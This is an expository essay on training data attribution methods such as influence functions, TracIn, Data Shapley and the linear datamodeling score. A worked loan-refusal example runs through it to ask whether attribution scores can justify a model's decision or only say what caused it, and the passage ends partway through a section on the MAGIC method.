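# Training data attribution: can it justify a model's output, or only say what caused it?

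## Tracing a decision back to the data a model learned from

Training data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's output back to the examples it learned from. Each method gives every training example a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output. In their survey *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) describe the underlying question as a counterfactual one about how adding or removing a training example would change the model's behaviour. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled data and debug models. Some also propose using them to hold the people who build and use models to account for the results. Better methods may not resolve the difficulty with this proposal, which is that a training example can help cause a decision without being a good reason for it.

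### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets using examples. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on those examples, and the training procedure changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. To find the direction of each step, it computes the gradient, a list of slopes that gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. It moves the parameters slightly against these slopes, then computes the gradient at the new values and repeats.

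Google's introductory course page *Linear regression* shows how a model learns to predict a car's miles per gallon from its weight, using data on seven cars. The model's two parameters start at zero, so it first predicts zero miles per gallon for every car, and its loss, the average squared error, is 303.71. The slopes of the loss for the two parameters are −119.7 and −34.3. Both are negative, so both parameters should go up. Raising each by a hundredth of the size of its slope brings them to 1.2 and 0.34 and lowers the loss to 170.84. Four more steps lower it to 42.17. The model's relation between weight and fuel use came from the seven cars, rather than from anyone writing it into the formula.

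The gradient in this procedure is an average with one term for each example, so every car has some effect on the final parameters. Attribution methods try to estimate that effect after training.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a very simple model that sorts applicants into risk bands by income, existing debt and similar features. The model estimates a new applicant's risk of default as the fraction of past borrowers in the same band who defaulted. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 0.5. One applicant falls into a band with five past borrowers, three of whom defaulted. The estimate is 0.6, so the lender refuses the loan.

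Five borrowers is absurdly few, but the use of bands is realistic. Under the capital rules of BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, a bank's exposure to a company, a government or another bank takes the one-year default probability of the borrower's internal grade. (Those rules concern how much capital the bank must hold, not whom it may turn away.)

The lender's table does not look like a trained model, but it is one, with a single parameter. Call the estimate *p*, and write a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The average squared loss over the five records and its slope are

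$$L(p)=\frac{3(1-p)^2+2p^2}{5}, \qquad \frac{dL}{dp}=2(p-0.6).$$

Starting from *p* = 0, the slope is −1.2. A step of one tenth of the slope raises *p* to 0.12, the next raises it to 0.216, and further steps bring it closer to 0.6, where the slope is zero. The loss there is 0.24. It cannot reach zero because no single number matches both the three borrowers who defaulted and the two who repaid. At 0.6, the upward push from the three defaults exactly cancels the downward push from the two repayments.

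With a model this small, we can find each record's effect by removing it and recalculating the estimate. Removing one of the defaults lowers the estimate to 2/4, or 0.5, which is not above the threshold, so the applicant gets the loan. Removing one of the repayments raises it to 0.75, so the applicant is still refused. Each of the three defaults was therefore necessary for the refusal, given the other four records.

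### When the model is a language model

Now suppose the lender drops the table and gives the application file to a language model, which learns to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it. The model rates the applicant as high risk, and the lender refuses the loan. Training still uses gradient steps to reduce a loss, but the loss now measures how badly the model predicts the text of its training documents.

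Much else is different, starting with the scale. In mid-2024 Cheng and colleagues put models such as Meta's Llama 3 at around 100 billion training examples and around 100 billion parameters. All the documents shifted the same parameters, one batch after another, so there is no band with a short list of records to inspect, and no document has its own separate place in the parameters. The documents include textbooks, news stories, forum arguments and fiction. Few resemble a loan record, and most have nothing to do with credit.

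Training also happens in stages. A developer first trains the model on a very large general dataset, then adjusts it on smaller sets of examples for particular tasks or to improve its behavior. The model could have learned to judge some kind of applicant harshly at any stage.

Deleting a record and checking the model's output again would require a new training run for each document or group of documents, which Cheng and colleagues consider impractical for large language models. Attribution methods instead estimate how the output would change. Influence functions, for example, use gradients to do this without retraining.

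*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a university textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), suggests that it is natural to ask a model "Which training datum did you look at to make this decision?" For the lender's table the question has a literal answer, because the lender did look at five records. For a language model it is a figure of speech, because the model produces its output from its parameters and whatever text the user has supplied, without consulting the training documents. Some systems also fetch documents at that moment and add them to the prompt, and *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) accordingly keeps this "input context" separate from training data. A lender could show an applicant the fetched documents without any attribution method, but it is difficult to trace an output back to the documents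 that shaped the parameters months earlier.

An applicant could not investigate those alone. When Cheng and colleagues wrote, no leading laboratory published the training data of its most advanced models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) points out that whether an outsider can run attribution depends largely on what the developer discloses.

### Three questions for the lender

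In the example of the five records, the refused applicant might ask the lender which records produced this result, whether the result is well supported, or whether the lender was entitled to decide this way. In ordinary talk, "why was I refused?" can mean any of these questions, but an answer to one may not answer the others.

An account of which records produced the result is an **explanation** of why it came about. Here it consists of the five records, the averaging and the threshold. An explanation can be true and complete even when the decision is a bad one. Suppose a clerk had mistakenly entered one of the repaid loans as a default. The correct estimate was then 2/5, and the applicant should have been given the loan. The explanation of the refusal is still the same, because the mistyped record was one of the five that produced it.

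Whether the result is well supported depends on how strong the records are as evidence. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give a useful way to analyze this in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, with lending as one of their cases. They compare the lender's actual decision with the decision it would make if it knew the true probability of default for people with the applicant's features, and with the decision it would make if it knew whether this applicant would default.

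The refusal can fail by either comparison. If the true default rate in the band is 0.4, which is below the threshold, a sample of five independent borrowers would still contain three or more defaults about 32 per cent of the time, and the lender would refuse people it should accept under its own rule. If the true rate is 0.6, the refusal is correct by the lender's standard, but this applicant may still be one of the four in ten who would have repaid. A lender that sets a threshold accepts that it will make some mistakes of this kind, and Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of how many as an ethical one.

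Whether the lender is entitled to refuse a loan also depends on whether it may refuse one person because of what other people did, whether it may lawfully and fairly use the features that define the band, and whether a person should have looked at the file. Better statistics would not settle any of these questions. An estimate based on fifty thousand borrowers could be accurate to the third decimal place and still rest on a feature, such as religion, that the lender had no right to use.

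**Justifying** a decision means giving reasons that really count in its favour and are enough to warrant it, and giving them to someone entitled to ask for them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, draw a similar distinction between epistemic justification, which concerns the reliability of a model's output, and moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy. They add that moral justification is hardly possible without epistemic justification, since an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair.

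Huang and Grote reserve "justification" for the use of a model as a whole, which experts assess on its overall track record, though they acknowledge that another philosopher, Dishaw, holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. The word needs to cover single decisions too, because the refused applicant is asking about one refusal, and a lender with an excellent record across ten thousand applicants may be unable to defend it.

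**Accountability** is a relation between people or institutions, so a past borrower's record cannot be accountable for anything. The lender is accountable for the refusal if it has to answer for it to someone, such as the applicant, a regulator or a court, and bear the consequences if the answer is poor.

Some technical work uses "accountability" in another sense. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define the accountability of a training stage as the final model's performance on some input minus the performance it would have had without that stage's parameter updates. This measures causal effect. It could help a developer work out where to look for the source of a fault, and it may help to show who should answer for the fault, but they would still have to give that answer.

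In **contestation**, the applicant replies by challenging the decision and demanding, on stated grounds, that the lender revoke or review it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, mentions a right to contest certain automated decisions. But *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed submissions responding to a discussion paper on AI, found no consensus on what contestability is, although the submissions treated it as a way to protect individuals.

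Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, so that a review should follow, but it need not prove the decision wrong. They contrast this with recourse, which takes the refusal as correct and advises the person on how to get a better result next time ("pay off the car loan and apply again"). Someone who contests a refusal suspects it was wrong and has the burden of finding the error, whereas the burden of showing that a model is reliable falls on its developers and the institution that uses it.

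### Why attribution looks like a tool of accountability

Several researchers hope that attribution will serve accountability. Zhang and colleagues say that tracing a model's behaviour to its origins is essential for "model debugging, auditing, and enforcing accountability". Cheng and colleagues expect that if AI laboratories let the public run attribution on their models, the laboratories would become more accountable for the accuracy of outputs, how they collect data and whether they pay creators fairly. They also expect most laboratories to decline, for much the same reasons. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), links attribution methods to regulation, which often calls for transparency and a user's right to an explanation. Data attribution would contribute by exposing the influence of the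 training data, including problematic samples behind biased behaviour.

This is reasonable, because people who answer for a decision usually begin by saying what they based it on, and a result is hard to check if nobody knows where it came from. An applicant who is shown the five records the lender relied on may spot a mistyped entry, or notice that two of the defaulters had lost their jobs in a factory closure that has no bearing on the present case. A method that could do the same for a language model would let people examine decisions that nobody, including the lender, can examine now.

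But laying out the records helped because the applicant could then ask whether they were correct and relevant. The scores don't answer either question. Some recent work on attribution methods acknowledges their limits. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on choosing what to train models on, concludes that attribution is distinctively useful for explanation. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, also from 2026, warns that scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation, and that anyone who uses them for such purposes should also consider independent evidence and the context. Wührl and colleagues ask what needs attribution in the first place, since "grass is green" needs no source but a newsworthy claim does.

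Suppose the methods worked perfectly, and the lender could give the refused applicant an exact list of the documents that caused the language model's output. The applicant would know what caused the refusal, but could anything on the list justify it or give the applicant grounds to have it overturned?

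## What an attribution score measures

Deleting one of the lender's five records and recalculating the estimate gives that record's **leave-one-out effect**, which is the change in a model's output after retraining without one training example. The effect is −0.10 for each default in that table and +0.15 for each repayment.

The leave-one-out definition is harder to apply to neural networks, including today's language models. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same documents produce different models. The difference between a run with a document and a run without it is therefore partly due to chance. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity among the reasons researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target for attribution. The effect is still the usual reference point,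 and the best-known way to estimate it without retraining is the influence function.

### Deriving the influence function

The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) uses essentially the first derivative of an estimator, the rate at which the estimate moves as one value gets slightly more weight. For an average, this derivative is the value minus the average (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026). It has no upper limit, so one billionaire can pull a town's average income far above what most residents earn.

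Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the same derivative to machine-learning models. They start from the trained parameters, which minimise the average loss over *n* examples, and give one example *z* a small extra weight ε:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\right].$$

The right-hand side means "the parameters θ that make the bracketed expression smallest". Every example already has a weight of 1/*n*, so setting ε to zero gives the original model, and setting it to −1/*n* gives the model retrained without *z*. The influence function estimates the difference between the two by measuring how fast the parameters change at ε = 0 and assuming that rate stays constant all the way to −1/*n*.

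To find the rate, use the fact that the slope of the bracket is zero at its minimum:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

As ε changes, the parameters have to move so that this sum stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

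where *H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. The last step is to choose an output *f*, such as the estimated risk of one applicant. The chain rule converts movement in the parameters into movement in the output, and multiplying by −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of removing the example:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

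The gradient on the right belongs to the training example, and it is large when the model fits that example badly. The gradient on the left belongs to the query, the case whose output needs explaining, and it gives the sensitivity of that output to each parameter. (Published versions often drop the 1/*n* or reverse the sign, so it is worth checking what a positive score means before reading anything into it.)

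The loss can be pictured as a bowl with the trained parameters at the bottom. The Hessian describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. Removing one example shifts the parameters very little in a sharply curved direction, because even a small movement there makes the model fit the other examples much worse. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. In a shallow direction, the same removal shifts the parameters further.

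One of Koh and Liang's experiments illustrates low resistance. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving one who had not and three who had, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. When they computed every training patient's influence on one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Presumably almost no other record constrained the parameter for being a child.

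The derivation assumes that the loss can be differentiated twice, that it curves upwards in every direction and so has a single lowest point, and that training reached exactly that point. The lender's table meets all three conditions.

### The loan, estimated and recalculated

At the trained estimate of 0.6, the loss on a default is (1 − *p*)², with a gradient of −0.8. The average loss has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, so the Hessian is just the number 2. The output is *p* itself, so its gradient is 1. The influence function therefore puts the effect of removing one default at

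$$\frac15\times 1\times\frac12\times(-0.8)=-0.08.$$

This predicts an estimate of 0.52 without that record, which is still above the threshold, so the lender would refuse the loan. The actual estimate is 0.50, and the lender would grant it.

An applicant who received only the influence scores would conclude that no single record made the difference, when any one of the three defaults did. The error arises because the formula assumes that the curvature of the loss stays the same when a record is removed, whereas each record contributes a fifth of that curvature. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studies the one-step Newton approximation, which takes more computation and uses the curvature of the remaining examples only. This estimate is exact when the loss is quadratic, and it gives the correct answer for the lender, −0.10.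 However, it requires a new Hessian for every removal, which is the kind of computation that influence functions are meant to avoid.

With more data, the discrepancy almost disappears. Suppose the band holds 100 past borrowers, 60 of whom defaulted, so the estimate is again 0.6. Removing one borrower who defaulted lowers it to 59/99, which is 0.596 to three decimal places, and the influence function gives the same figure.

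### When no single record matters

The bigger table creates another difficulty, which better arithmetic does not solve. Removing any one of the 100 records leaves the estimate close to 0.6 and the applicant is still refused, so no single record is necessary for the refusal. But the records matter together, because removing 20 of the defaults leaves 40 defaults in 80 records, or 0.50, and the applicant gets the loan.

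Philosophers call a result overdetermined when its causes were more than enough to produce it. In their standard example, two assassins fire at once and each shot is fatal by itself, so the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired.

Duplicates can produce the same situation without adding any information. Suppose a clerk enters each of the original five records twice. The table now has ten records and six defaults, and the estimate is still 0.6. Removing one copy of a default lowers the estimate to 5/9, about 0.56, and the lender still refuses the loan, so no single entry is necessary for the refusal any longer. Removing both copies lowers it to 4/8, and the lender grants the loan. Training data for language models often repeat the same passages many times, so a leave-one-out effect near zero may mean only that another copy was available.

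The obvious remedy is to score groups of examples. The standard method adds up the influence of the members, so for removing 20 defaults from the table of 100 it predicts a fall of 20 × 0.004 = 0.08. The real fall is 0.10. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that influences add up this way only in the approximation, and that the true effect of removing a group need not be a sum. They add a term for each pair of examples, based on how the output curves as the parameters move. These terms would not correct the lender's shortfall, which comes from the way the parameter shifts. The lender's output is the parameter itself, so it has no curvature and the terms would be zero.

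How much the approximation's error matters depends on the data. Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five datasets, with each group containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the examples. They chose groups that would strain the approximation, for example by combining points with similar features, and retrained simple classifiers without each group. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. The researchers also constructed artificial data on which the prediction had the wrong sign, so the close match in ranking cannot be assumed for other datasets.

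Another approach is to find the smallest group of examples whose removal would reverse a decision. Economists use a version of this to test their own studies. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) is about when dropping a little data would greatly change a result. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, did the same for text classifiers, partly to help people contest predictions. Their simplest algorithm adds up the examples' estimated influence, largest first, until the total crosses the threshold. On the table of 100 it would return 25 defaults, because 25 × 0.004 = 0.10, although 20 are enough. A second version updates the model after each pass and tries to shrink the set. For one classifier of film reviews, it cut the average size from 247 examples to 151. It found a set for 78 per cent of the reviews tested, but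 for only 12 per cent of the student essays in another dataset.

### Which counterfactual is the cause?

The ordinary test for a cause is whether the result would have happened without it, but this test can miss causes. It counts every default in the table of five as a cause of the refusal but no record in the table of 100, even though the lender used the same rule in both cases and had only records to apply it to.

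A common fix in philosophy is to count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that would have been sufficient for the outcome. It takes 41 defaults to outweigh the 40 repayments, so each default is a necessary part of some set of 41. On this view, all 60 defaults are causes and no repayment is. This seems to me the best use of the word "cause", but it doesn't help the applicant much, because they learn only that everyone who defaulted counts equally.

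The smallest-group test is less useful than it looks because many groups can satisfy it. Removing any 20 of the 60 defaults reverses the prediction, and there are roughly four quadrillion such sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that several distinct sets may reverse the same prediction. An algorithm that returns one of them has found a true counterfactual without identifying a unique set of responsible records.

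A group of examples is informative when we choose it for a reason other than its scores. If 20 of the defaulters had all lost their jobs in one factory closure, then "without the closure you would have got the loan" is worth knowing, because there is an argument for leaving those people out. Koh and colleagues also chose their groups before calculating influence. To study what each crowdworker had contributed to a dataset of sentence pairs, they grouped the examples by worker. Retraining without the most prolific worker's 35,000 examples made the model worse overall, but across all the workers, the number of examples each had written did not predict their influence.

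The counterfactual must also specify what, if anything, replaces the record. If one of the original three defaults was a typing error, deleting it gives 0.50, but correcting it gives 0.40. Koh and Liang give a separate formula for altering an example, which is the right one to use when a record is faulty.

### Averaging over other training sets

Instead of asking what happens when a record leaves the actual table, some methods average its effect over many possible tables. Data Shapley borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing the winnings among players who cooperated. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes the translation: data points or data sources are the players, and the value is the only one that satisfies a particular set of axioms. If *V*(*S*) is the score achieved by training on a subset *S* of the data, the value of example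 *i* is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

This is the average amount that *i* adds to *V* when the examples are added one at a time in random order. In *Data Shapley* (2019), which rejects leave-one-out valuation as inequitable, *V* is the performance of the trained model. The same formula works for a single decision if *V* is 1 when a table leads to refusal and 0 when it does not, with an empty table counted as no refusal. In the table of five, each default then has a value of 8/15, about 0.53, and each repayment has a value of −0.30. Three times 8/15 minus twice 0.30 is exactly 1, so the values add up to the one refusal. The leave-one-out effect of each default in that table is 1, so the three defaults add up to 3. In the table of 100, every leave-one-out effect is 0, while the Shapley value of each default is small but positive.

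Datamodels estimate a similar average statistically. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each one's output for a single query, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. The coefficients are the attribution scores. In *Datamodels* (2022), a formula of this kind almost perfectly predicted the outputs of image classifiers trained on new subsets, once the researchers had averaged the real outputs over 100 models per subset. The drawback of the method is the amount of retraining it requires.

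These scores handle overdetermination much better than leave-one-out effects do because they consider thousands of training sets that the lender never had. That is reasonable for dividing payment among data owners, but it is less clear that it tells a refused applicant what they want to know. The lender made the decision with one table, while the value these scores assign to a default depends partly on what would have happened with tables of two or three people.

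### What influence functions estimate in neural networks

Neural networks break the assumptions of the derivation. Their loss has many low points instead of one, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Researchers had long known that influence functions often predicted the results of retraining badly in this setting. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the mismatch to five sources.

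Two are approximation errors. One comes from assuming a rate of change stays constant, and the other from computing the inverse Hessian only roughly. Both turned out to be small for most networks.

Most of the mismatch came from differences between retraining and the calculation that influence functions approximate. Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum of the loss, while the formula only describes the area around the existing one. Users also add a "damping" term to make the Hessian invertible, which in effect penalizes moving the parameters far. If the original training stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training rather than from deleting the example.

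Bae and colleagues wrote down the problem that remains when these differences are built in. They call its solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With θ*ˢ* for the parameters of the finished model, it is

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. *D* is a Bregman divergence, a measure of difference built from the loss; for squared error, it is the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The second term favours a higher loss on example *z*, and the third keeps the parameters near their current values. The PBRF therefore describes how a finished model changes if someone makes it fit one example less well while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

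For the lender's table, with λ set to zero, the solution is *p* = 0.50, the same as retraining. In neural networks the two differ. Bae and colleagues trained several networks on images of handwritten digits and deleted randomly chosen training examples one at a time. They then compared the changes in test loss predicted by influence estimates with the results of three kinds of recalculation. The table gives the correlation for each kind.

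| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiment used only 20 deletions per network, so I would not draw any conclusion from the difference between −0.55 and 0.45. The contrast with the last column, though, is too consistent to be chance. That contrast is partly by design, because Bae and colleagues defined the PBRF to differ from the formula only by the two approximation errors. The experiment shows that those errors are small in practice.

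They conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people thought they were asking, and that this is good enough for jobs like finding mislabelled examples. That seems fair for debugging, where the developer has a finished model and wants to know what to look at. It is less helpful to the applicant, who wants to know whether the loan would have been refused if the lender's model had never seen a certain document. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF as the target for language models, so scores of that kind have the same limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the PBRF as a classical remedy for the unrealistic assumptions in the original derivation.

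### Following the training run

The remaining methods are based on how the model reached its final parameters. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which follows the loss on a query through training and credits each example with the changes that occurred when the training procedure used it. TracIn doesn't remove any examples, even hypothetically. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, the training set stays fixed while time varies. For each step that used example *z*, TracIn multiplies the gradient of *z* by the gradient of the query and by the step size, then adds up the results. The practical version uses a few saved checkpoints instead of storing every step of a long run.

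The lender's model is small enough to trace completely. Here the trace measures each example's effect on the estimate instead of the loss. Training started at *p* = 0 with steps of one tenth of the slope. On the first step, each default pushed the estimate up by 0.04 and the repayments had no effect, because a prediction of zero was already right for them. On later steps, the repayments pushed it down. After 100 steps, each default had pushed the estimate up by a total of 1.72 and each repayment had pushed it down by 2.28. The three defaults and two repayments together moved it by 3 × 1.72 − 2 × 2.28 = 0.60, which is the final estimate. Another 100 steps would roughly double both totals but leave the estimate at 0.60. A traced score therefore records how much an example pushed the estimate during training, even though other examples may have cancelled much of that push.

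Unrolled methods account for the cancelling. They take the effect of an example at one step and carry it forward through all the later ones. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, define the target precisely: the change in the final model's loss on a query if the training run had left one example out of one particular update and had otherwise gone ahead as before. Apart from a division by the batch size, the estimate for an example used at step *s* of a run of *T* steps is

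$$\eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

where η is the step size, *I* is the identity matrix and *f* is the loss on the query. The product in the middle is what TracIn lacks. For the lender, each later step multiplies the effect by 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.8. The push of 0.04 that a default gave on the first step has shrunk to about 0.004 after ten more steps. If one adds up the surviving effects of a default over a long run, the total settles at 0.08, the same figure that the influence function gave.

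For a neural network there is no such guarantee of agreement, and the unrolled estimate has the advantage of not assuming a single minimum or a finished run. However, it needs a record of the run, and its formula has to match the training procedure actually used. Deng and colleagues found that existing versions often did not match. The score also depends on when a document is used, so two identical copies can receive quite different scores if one is used early in training and the other near the end.

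## How accurate the scores are for large models

An attribution score predicts what would happen if a developer retrained the model on slightly different data. Anyone can check that prediction by hand for the lender's table, but checking it for a neural network takes many new training runs, so researchers have mostly done so on small models or on a short last stage of training. One recent method predicts the effect of removing small random sets of training examples almost perfectly in models of up to two billion parameters, but explaining a single output takes several times as much computation as training the model did. Methods that need less computation have done much worse in the same kind of test.

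### Testing a score by retraining

The usual yardstick is the **linear datamodeling score**, or LDS. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it as follows. They pick a random set of training examples to leave out, say 1 per cent of the data, train a model on the rest and record its output on one query. They also predict that output from the attribution scores, without any training. After repeating this for many random sets, they check whether the predictions put the sets in the right order. If τ*ᵢ* is the estimated effect of removing example *i*, and *S*₁ to *S*ₘ are the sets, then

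$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\left(\Big[\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big]_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big[f(D\setminus S_j)-f(D)\Big]_{j=1}^{m}\right),$$

where *D* is the full training set, *f* is the output of a model trained on the data in brackets, and ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. A value of 1 means that the predicted order was exactly right, and 0 means that it had no relation to the real one. Researchers then average the result over many queries.

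Because only the order counts, a method can get a perfect LDS while underestimating the size of every change. For the lender's five records, the influence function predicts a change of −0.08 for removing a default and +0.12 for removing a repayment, but the real changes are −0.10 and +0.15. The order is right, so the LDS is 1, even though the error is large enough to get the lender's decision wrong.

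The test is also expensive. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) compared their predictions with 300 retrained models. This was feasible because their language model has 92 million parameters and they retrained only its final stage, on 2,048 examples. If one training run cost ten million dollars, 300 of them would cost three billion.

### How influence functions reached language models

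*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) recounts two discouraging early findings from *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). Influence estimates could disagree with leave-one-out retraining, and they were sensitive to the network's depth, its regularisation (the penalty on large parameters) and the choice of query. Later researchers attributed part of these problems to how Basu and colleagues had set up the evaluation.

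The size of the Hessian was a separate obstacle. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and the influence function needs its inverse. An approximation called EK-FAC makes this manageable by discarding information in stages. It ignores the curvature of the network itself and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. It then treats the layers as if they did not interact. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are independent of the gradients on the outgoing side, so two small tables can replace one very large one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table has a trillion entries and the two small ones have two million between them. Finally, as Heo and colleagues explain, EK-FAC keeps the directions that the small tables define but uses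 training data to re-estimate how sharply the loss curves along each one.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues used this approximation to compute scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They could not feasibly check the scores by retraining models of that size.

Hong and colleagues later tested whether the quality of the Hessian approximation matters. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, using 1,617 images of eight by eight pixels. More faithful approximations consistently gave better scores, and most of the loss in accuracy came from wrong curvature values of the kind that EK-FAC's last step corrects. This supports the work on better approximations, but tests on networks this small don't show how much error remains in a language model.

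Later studies reported negative results on language models themselves. According to *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that influence functions consistently performed poorly, and attributed this partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work among studies in which deleting or reweighting the examples selected by influence functions often had little more effect than doing the same to random examples.

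### When a new seed matters as much as the data

The scores' poor record may be partly due to the test rather than the scores themselves. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "just noisy". The seed is a number that sets the random starting parameters and the order of the data, so changing it produces a different model even when the data stay the same.

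Suppose that, over many training runs, the lender's language model puts an applicant's risk at 0.505 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. Suppose also that removing one document lowers the average to 0.504. Someone who trains once with the document and once without it will typically see a difference of two or three hundredths, in either direction, and nearly all of it will be chance. For a shift of size δ to stand out from noise of size σ by two standard errors, the number of runs *n* on each side has to satisfy

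$$\delta=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{8\times0.02^2}{0.001^2}=3200.$$

Measuring the effect of one document on one applicant would take 3,200 training runs with the document and another 3,200 without it. A score could predict the average effect perfectly and still look worthless when tested against a single pair of runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of possible outputs changes. They define the distributional influence of an example as the difference between the output distributions from training with and without it. These distributions can differ in their average, which is roughly what the LDS already tests, but also in their spread. In a small regression task, they found an example that an ordinary influence score would have ranked too low, because removing it moved the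 average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

In the lender's case, if the outputs follow a bell curve and the threshold is 0.5, about 60 per cent of training runs lead to a refusal with the document and 58 per cent without it. Saying that the document raised the chance of refusal by two percentage points is less satisfying than saying it caused the refusal, but it would still be true if the lender trained the model again. The experiments behind this proposal have so far been small, and include tests on networks that predict the strength of concrete and recognise handwritten digits.

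*f-INE* (2025) documents that influence scores also vary across random seeds. It proposes treating influence as a hypothesis test that compares a distribution of gradient similarities computed with the training example against one computed without it. However, *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, reports that changing the training seed or the random subsets barely affected the LDS of most methods, at least for two small image classifiers. The two findings are compatible because an LDS summarises many examples and queries, so it can stay steady while individual scores change. An applicant who receives one list of influential documents should want to know how much of it would stay the same with a different seed.

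### Following one run exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that training on the same data always produces the same model. They then ask how that model would have turned out without some of the examples. This would appeal to an applicant, because one particular model produced the refusal.

The MAGIC method works backwards through the recorded training run to perform exactly the unrolled calculation described earlier. The only approximation left is the assumption that the effect of removing an example is proportional to the effect of slightly reducing its weight.

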